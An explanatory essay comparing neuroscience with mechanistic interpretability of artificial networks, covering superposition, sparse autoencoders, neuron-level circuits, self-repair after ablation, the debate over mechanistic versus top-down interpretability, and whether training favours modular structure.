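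Stan Kerstjens, who works with Zador, studies how a growing cell gets information about its position in the brain. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A new theory of brain development* describes how the researchers followed thousands of genes through successive generations of cells in a zebrafish. Kerstjens had earlier proposed that a cell's ancestry can indicate its position, because closely related cells tend to have similar gene activity and to lie near one another. A theory like this could explain how the fly's compass neurons connect with the right offset, but it would not show that the finished circuit tracks the fly's heading.

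For artificial networks, some researchers expect a full mathematical theory of learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it "learning mechanics". They cite simple laws that hold across many networks, and simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly. Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by two weights in a row and has to learn to multiply it by s. If the weights start out small and equal, their product p changes at the rate

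dp/dt = 2p × (s − p)

Starting from 0.01, p gets halfway to its target after about 0.75 units of time if s is 4, and after about 2.3 if s is 1, so the network learns the stronger relationship first. In 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues used a larger version of this model to explain why children learn broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones.

The theory Simon and colleagues have in mind would mostly describe averages and totals. They expect it to support research on a network's internal parts, as physics supports biology. Such explanations still depend on division, but they divide the process that makes the network rather than the network itself. Driscoll and colleagues did this when they tested how allowing negative activity affects where a network's motifs form.

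### Does accurate prediction count as understanding?

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise objects and compared them with neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain. Their best model predicted about half of the variation that any model could have explained. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a similar network to design images that made chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex respond more strongly than natural images did. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues, working with the MICrONS project, presented a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on.

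These models are useful because a researcher can test a million images on one overnight and then show an animal only the most informative ones. Designing an image that controls a neuron is a harder test of a model than predicting the neuron's response to an ordinary photograph.

Even so, a good prediction doesn't show that the model works like the brain. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks in 2024 and found that very different designs predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well. These designs can't all have the brain's internal organisation, so this is another case of non-identifiability.

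Chirimuuta has argued that accuracy and understanding often conflict, because the models that predict best tend to be the hardest for scientists to follow. Viren Jain and Jeff Lichtman (2026) hope that AI will help create a new, "functionally grounded" definition of understanding the brain. If that definition required only successful prediction, a researcher could meet it with a model as opaque as the brain itself. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the same problem for artificial networks, where a researcher may know every connection, the learning rule and every training example, and still have to work out what would count as understanding the network.

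*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how researchers drew an explanation from a predictive model. To judge depth, the brain has to work out which points in the left eye's image match which points in the right eye's. Nuno Goncalves and Andrew Welchman trained a network to do this and then traced the strengths and signs of its weights. The network relied mainly on negative weights that suppressed false matches, although they had expected it to look for correct ones.

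Suppose ten points match at the correct depth, while at a wrong depth five match by chance and five do not. Counting only matches gives scores of 10 and 5. Subtracting the mismatches gives 10 and 0, which are easier to tell apart. Goncalves and Welchman had to examine what the network's connections were doing to learn that it subtracts mismatches, because the accuracy of its answers could not have shown this.

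## What has been found inside artificial neural networks?

Goncalves and Welchman could explain how their network judged depth because they could read all its weights. Researchers have the same access to far larger networks. They can record every unit without noise, set any unit to zero and rerun the same input, as Jonas and Kording could with the 6502 chip. Most recent work is on language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text.

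Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates step by step. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token on its own, using thousands of units that researchers call neurons. Both add their results to the list. At the end, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

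### Selective units and early circuits

The first large studies looked at networks that recognise images. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how selectively each unit responded to one class of image, then disabled units to see how much accuracy fell. Units that responded mainly to one class, such as cats, mattered no more on average than units with a confusing mixture of responses. But Hu and colleagues note that David Bau and colleagues later found that changing some interpretable units did affect a network's behaviour.

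In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced, from input to output, how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes a certain kind of sentence. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. They identified 26 heads in this circuit. With the other heads set to their average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

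Tom Lieberum and colleagues tried a similar analysis in 2023 on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model more than 500 times as large. They found heads that form part of the mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions. These heads pass on the letter of the correct answer, and the team explained them partly by the answer's position in the list. The explanation worked well when the options were labelled A to D, but it was too narrow and accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters.

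### More features than neurons

MLP neurons were harder to explain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes, formally a direction in its activations. Ideally each neuron would encode one feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

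One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored how this works in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to represent. It can place the features 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

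If feature 1 has a strength of 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. Feature 1 gives 1, which is correct. Features 2 and 3 each give −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although neither is present, and this false signal is called interference.

The network can remove it by turning negative readings into zero, but only if one feature is active at a time:

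| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at once, each appears at half its real strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, such overlaps make up only about 1% of the occasions when any feature is active. If each is active half the time, overlaps make up 57%. A network that instead gave each neuron one feature would lose the third feature every time it occurred, so the benefit of superposition outweighs the interference when features are rare.

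Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the networks kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks kept more of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) stresses that setting negative readings to zero is essential because it suppresses small amounts of interference.

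These experiments showed that superposition can happen, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can spread features across neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The earlier pair of neurons that followed a + b and a − b + 1 is an example, and so is some of the mixed selectivity in the cortex.

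Bricken and colleagues found another cause of neurons that respond to more than one feature. For example, a neuron might be either on or off, with four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly, but when the neuron is off, the model has to guess among the other three. Its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

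### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition hides a network's features, researchers need a way to recover them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations, x, of one layer.
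2. The autoencoder calculates a strength for each feature, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
3. It rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length 1.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the loss

L = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

averaged over all the recorded activations. The first term is the error in rebuilding them. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

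The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the right directions. In the example with three features, feature 2 alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains d₂ can rebuild them with a single strength of 1. A dictionary with only the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has the lower penalty.

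The penalty also makes the autoencoder's value for the feature slightly too low. If λ is 0.1 and the dictionary contains d₂, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1 × f, which is lowest when f is 0.95 instead of 1.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Hebrew text, although no neuron responded specifically to it. To measure how interpretable the neurons and features were, one of the researchers scored them out of 14 without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

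They measured completeness separately, by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's version. This harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as ablating the whole layer did, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They warn that the remainder may involve a long tail of rare features that each add very little.

As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the same network with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. The features in the trained network therefore reflect something the network learned, not just patterns in the text.

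### Two tests of autoencoder features

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations fitted to labelled examples, detected it almost perfectly, even in kinds of request missing from its training. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

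This was a fair test of usefulness but a weaker test of whether the features are real parts. The researchers had labelled examples of what they were looking for, which suits a probe. Autoencoders might still help to find things that nobody has thought to label. But the result suggests that the translation into features loses information in the model.

In the same month, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related dictionary to trace chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their dictionary imitated how the MLP blocks transform their inputs, instead of only rewriting activations. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the output. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California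 ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is a share of prompts and is based on their own judgement, so it can't be compared with the 79% from the one-layer model. Even the successful graphs left out part of the computation, including why attention heads attended to particular tokens.

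### Training with fewer connections

Researchers can also try to train a network that is easier to understand part by part. Bricken and colleagues had tried forcing most neurons to stay inactive, but the neurons that remained active were still polysemantic. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited each neuron to a few connections. They trained small transformers on computer code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero.

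They measured success by the size of the circuit needed for a simple task. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could without letting the loss rise above a fixed level. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse network, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can draw this mechanism and check each connection.

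However, sparse networks take much more computation to train to the same level of ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large models have many billions. Their work shows that a language model can be trained to have readable parts, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have them.

### The return to neurons

Other researchers have questioned whether ordinary neurons are as unreadable as they seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers looked for a small set of neurons that controlled this preference, and set the other neurons to their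 average activations.

If m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) ÷ (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 with no neurons, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

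The second measure, completeness, detects substitutes that a circuit leaves out. If neurons A and B can each perform the task alone, a circuit containing only A scores a perfect 1 for faithfulness, but it scores 1 for completeness instead of the ideal 0.

Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on both with about 200 neurons, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the network applies a nonlinear rule to each neuron separately. This makes individual neurons special, as the limit at zero may do in a brain. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for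 the steps of the Dallas question, and changing them changed the answer.

The experiment covered only one narrow behaviour, choosing between two forms of a verb, and it left the attention heads working. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can push the output in two opposite directions. Cammarata treats these as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

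Cammarata thinks many neurons look polysemantic because they start with one job and expand from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. With ordinary improvements to its design and no change in its size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

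These estimates are far from the median score of 0 that neurons received in 2023. The models, the tools and the way researchers judge a neuron have all changed. Bricken and colleagues deliberately sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing at its strongest activations may respond to other things more weakly. Cammarata says that these weaker responses are mostly to related things, and warns that his percentages depend on where he sets the threshold.

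### Do weak activations matter?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs its weak activations. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come when it is strongly active, which is also when it is easiest to describe.

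They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would help pick out a passage about Colorado.

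In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, since subject-verb agreement is only a tiny part of predicting text. It does mean that a complete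 explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of parts, even if every part has a clear label.

### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. To read these directions, they used the J-lens, a method for identifying the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) warn that some of the measurements the J-lens averages are very noisy, and they present an improved version.

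In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The two subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be distributed over many neurons and still be interpretable.

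The John neuron also shows why researchers can disagree about the same results. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether its inputs form a coherent set and whether it plays one causal role. The John neuron's inputs don't seem to form a coherent set, but it does seem to play one causal role.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also did worse than trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's test. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

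Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons that all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap.

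*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, by contrast, finds that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the main patterns of activity across many neurons give more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons do. AlexNet is old, and the retrained InceptionV1 suggests that this finding may not apply to current designs. The choice of text also matters. In reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody expects. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on an unusual prompt, just as the explanation of Chinchilla's heads failed on unfamiliar labels.

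### Different parts from the same network

Autoencoders can also produce different features from the same activations. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of a Llama model, changing only the random starting values. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only about 30% of them were shared between runs.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that some features can be broken down further. One for Einstein divided into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, and the activations don't determine whether it should count as one part or three.

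This is non-identifiability, but it does not necessarily apply to every property of the features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces that features occupy can recur even when the individual features do not. Suppose one autoencoder has features at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another has features at 45 and 135 degrees. No feature in the first matches one in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Some individual features also recur. The Hebrew feature had a correlation of 0.92 with one that Bricken and colleagues found in a second transformer.

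Circuits show a similar pattern. In 2024 Curt Tigges followed circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Particular attention heads gained and lost roles, but the circuit's procedure stayed much the same. The same explanation can therefore hold for different models even if a list of their components does not, just as one explanation of the pyloric rhythm holds for different lobsters.

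### When later layers compensate

Ablating part of an artificial network can mislead researchers about what that part does, just as lesions can in brains. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the name "Mary", other heads that had contributed little began to copy it instead. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and ablating it causes later parts to add 2 more than usual. The score falls by only 1, which understates the head's contribution by two-thirds.

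Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair in several families of language model in 2024. It was rarely complete, and its strength varied widely between prompts. Some of it came from sources other than backup parts. Before calculating its final scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. In addition, some later neurons normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that head is ablated.

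In the finches that lost Nif, recovery took two days and probably involved changes in the neurons. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so self-repair happens within a single calculation. Researchers can therefore measure it directly by recording every later part with and without the ablation. They can also hold the later parts at their original values to find out what the ablated part contributed on its own.

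### From labelled parts to a whole model

Researchers can now trace some narrow behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement, through ordinary models with billions of weights. They can also describe what most neurons in a much larger model respond to, if the Goodfire estimates hold up. But these descriptions do not yet explain how the neurons work together, and attribution graphs explain this for only one prompt at a time.

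Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, identify an obstacle to combining these graphs into a general explanation. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, a later neuron that detects feature 2 by reading its direction would also have a weight of −0.5 from feature 1, even if the two features are unrelated. On a prompt where feature 1 is inactive, this weight has no effect, so the graph leaves it out. But a researcher who tried to read the whole mechanism from the weights would find this accidental connection mixed in with the useful ones.

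Circuits built from neurons avoid the errors that a learned dictionary introduces, but their signals still pass through a residual stream where directions overlap. The most complete mechanistic explanations so far cover small networks or single behaviours in larger ones. Nobody has yet explained most of what a large language model does in terms of its parts and their interactions.

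## Do the difficulties of neuroscience carry over to artificial networks?

Some people who doubt that anyone will explain AI models by their parts point to the history of neuroscience. Their argument has four steps:

1. Brains and trained artificial networks are the same kind of system.
2. After two centuries of work, neuroscientists have not managed to explain brains by their parts.
3. They have failed because brains are complex, not because they lack access to the neurons.
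4. Artificial networks are complex too, so researchers will fail to explain them even with full access.

Neuroscientists can explain the crab's pyloric rhythm and the fly's compass by their parts, and partly explain how monkeys recognise faces, so the claim that they have failed is too strong. But nobody has explained a whole brain or a broad ability such as reasoning, and those are closer to what people want to understand in a language model.

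### A case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a broader version of this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and together do things that a few components could not. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track every air molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

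Like Lillicrap and Kording, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a short description could capture a large network. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if anyone could reduce such a model to a paragraph, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for determining whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem "ages ago".

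A summary of a model will also leave out edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these are often the cases in which an AI system is dangerous.

Finally, they cite the field's record. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, but they hardly changed when researchers gave some of the network's layers random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in a different collection of text it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the partial explanation of Chinchilla's attention heads and Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders, and conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

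That judgement was harsh even in 2025, and researchers have since traced several narrow behaviours through ordinary language models. Saliency maps are also weak evidence, because they describe the input and do not divide the network into parts. The BERT result is more relevant, because it shows that a neuron can look selective when researchers have tested it on too few things, as a concept cell can when tested with only 100 pictures. Researchers can correct this by using more varied text.

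### Can anyone understand a terabyte?

The argument about length assumes that a person has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. But engineers can study a computer chip's adder without thinking about its decoder, so a complete description of the chip can be very long without being hard to use.

An explanation of an AI model could be made up of one-kilobyte paragraphs, each describing one part of the model in terms of ten smaller parts. With nine levels below the top, it would cover a billion of the smallest parts. It would contain about 1.1 billion paragraphs, or 1.1 terabytes, so it may be as large as the model. Yet a reader could get from the top to any of the smallest parts by reading only ten paragraphs.

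A written explanation of a model works only if each paragraph makes sense without most of the others. The model therefore has to be nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, meaning that its parts interact only weakly with one another. A chip is nearly decomposable, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether a language model is too, because they can't tell from the size of its file.

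Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that explaining something involves compressing it, but they note that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A good explanation picks out regularities. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a list of a pendulum's positions at a million moments. A model that handles new inputs well must have learned some regularities too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand these regularities the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

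Edge cases are a more serious problem than the length of an explanation. A person could follow any single line of reasoning in a terabyte of explanation but could never read all of it, and a dangerous exception might be in a part that nobody read. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and could do much of the reading, but people would then have to trust the agents.

### Working from the top down

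Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. For example, researchers might give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for an honest answer, and record its activations. If the average activations are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones, the difference, (2, −1), is a candidate direction for honesty. Researchers can monitor activity along this direction, or increase it to push the model towards honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed some dangerous knowledge from them.

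Researchers who take this approach reject neurons and circuits as the right parts, but they still divide the model into parts. If changing the honesty direction doesn't affect the rest of the model's behaviour, they can study that direction largely on its own. Meteorologists also divide the weather into parts, such as fronts and storms, even though they ignore single molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main evidence for the top-down approach is that a model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that single components reveal far less than the organisation between them. But mice usually still licked in the correct direction after researchers silenced half of a motor area, and that area contained two modules that could restore each other. A system can therefore keep working after losing a part and still have separable parts.

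### The same comparison as a reason for hope

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks artificial networks are like living things, but he finds this encouraging. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he says he once thought the likeness to brains was superficial, but changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. For example, some neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, each respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and written words, much as concept cells do.

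Olah compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists performing the first dissections. Separately trained networks often develop the same features and circuits, just as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently. If so, an explanation of one network may help explain others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. Olah calls his analogies speculative and says readers should take them "with a big grain of salt".

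Hendrycks and Hiscott reach the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison because biology offers examples that support each conclusion. Anatomists found organs with clear functions, but neuroscientists still can't explain thought. The comparison alone doesn't show whether a language model will be more like an organ or more like thought in this respect.

Brains may also be easier to divide into parts than artificial networks. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* notes that brain regions specialise in fairly similar ways across people, which gives researchers a rough idea of what to look for. It also suggests that a single biological neuron may represent a more complex concept than an artificial one can, so an artificial network might have to spread the same concept over many units.

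### Which obstacles disappear?

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists ways his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. The table compares the main obstacles in neuroscience with the situation in artificial networks.

| Obstacle in neuroscience | In artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record only some of the neurons | Disappears: they can record every unit on millions of inputs |
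| They do not know the strengths of many connections or the properties of many cells | Disappears: they can read every weight and know the rule each unit follows |
| Neuromodulators and other signals bypass the wiring | Disappears: every signal passes through a known calculation |
| They cannot repeat an experiment on exactly the same brain | Disappears: they can copy a network and rerun it |
| Different parameters can produce the same behaviour | Remains: networks can differ inside and still behave alike |
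| Many neurons carry information jointly | Remains: features can be spread across units and can overlap |
| Other parts compensate for damage | Remains, but researchers can measure it directly |
| Some tasks engage the whole system | Remains: predicting one word of ordinary text can involve hundreds of thousands of neurons |
| The system is very large | Grows: developers keep building larger models |

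Researchers in different laboratories can examine the same unit in the image network InceptionV1 and build on one another's results, whereas neuroscientists lose access to a neuron when the animal dies or the electrode comes out. Many artificial networks also reuse the same weights in different places, so they have fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. However, most of these benefits require access to a model's weights, which companies keep secret for many leading models.

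A large language model has far more weights than a fly's brain has synapses, but far fewer than a human brain has. Neuroscientists can spend decades studying one species of worm, while a language model may be obsolete within a year.

The table suggests that complexity is not the only thing that has held neuroscientists back. Predictions of the worm's responses improved greatly once researchers estimated the strengths of its synapses, and in an artificial network they would know the connection strengths from the start. But access to such details is not enough by itself, as the study of the 6502 chip showed and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out for AI models.

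Full access also makes it easier to expose bad methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscientists' standard tools on artificial networks. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes worrying results from AI research. For example, an intervention can lead researchers to wrongly link a group of units to a function, and they can sometimes change a specific output by editing weights outside the part they had identified as responsible for it.

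Methods can also be useful in both fields. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes using a type of sparse autoencoder to separate the signals in single neurons. For example, some dopamine neurons respond both to how valuable an event is and to how noticeable it is, and the method can separate these two components.

### Does training favour separable parts?

Simon expected evolution to produce nearly decomposable systems, but training an artificial network is a different process. Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that two conditions make modules more likely to form.

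In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

where XOR is the "exactly one" rule. Circuits that evolved towards this goal alone usually had no clear modules. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND. The circuits now developed one module for x and y, another for z and w, and a final one that combined their results. A circuit built this way can adapt to the new goal by changing only the final module. The two researchers got similar results with small neural networks. Modules appeared when the changing goals shared the same smaller problems, and they tended to fade when the goal stopped changing.

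In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if connections are costly. Their networks looked at eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. Some networks evolved for accuracy alone, and others also faced a penalty for their connections. The researchers measured modularity as

Q = share of connections within modules − share expected by chance

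If 80% of a network's connections lie within its two modules and chance would give 50%, Q is 0.3. Q was typically about 0.18 in networks without the penalty and about 0.42 in networks with it. About half of the runs with the penalty produced networks that processed the left and right sides in separate modules, which hardly ever happened without it.

These networks were tiny and evolved through random changes, whereas modern networks are trained by calculating how to adjust each weight. Results from networks trained in the modern way are mixed. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues found that many trained image networks divide into clusters more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled, but clusters in the wiring may not do separate jobs.

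In the same year, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for functional parts by finding which weights a network needed for each smaller task. Their networks often used different weights for different operations. However, when a network had to do the same kind of addition in two places, it tended to learn addition twice instead of reusing the same weights. In 2023, Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick trained networks on tasks that combined two simpler judgements. They could often find a group of weights for one judgement and remove it while leaving the network's ability to make the other judgement largely intact.

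Neither pressure is strong in the usual training of language models. Training often penalises large weights, but not the number or length of connections. Text presents many tasks that share smaller problems, such as grammar, but each training step usually averages over a mixture of texts, so the goal changes little from one step to the next.

Developers could add these pressures on purpose. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each unit a position in space and penalised long connections, which made the modules in small networks easier to see. OpenAI similarly trained sparse language models, which have smaller circuits. How well an artificial network divides into parts therefore depends partly on its developers' choices, which is not true of brains.

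### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a network contains a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it may take too long. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the mathematical problem of deciding whether a given network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input.
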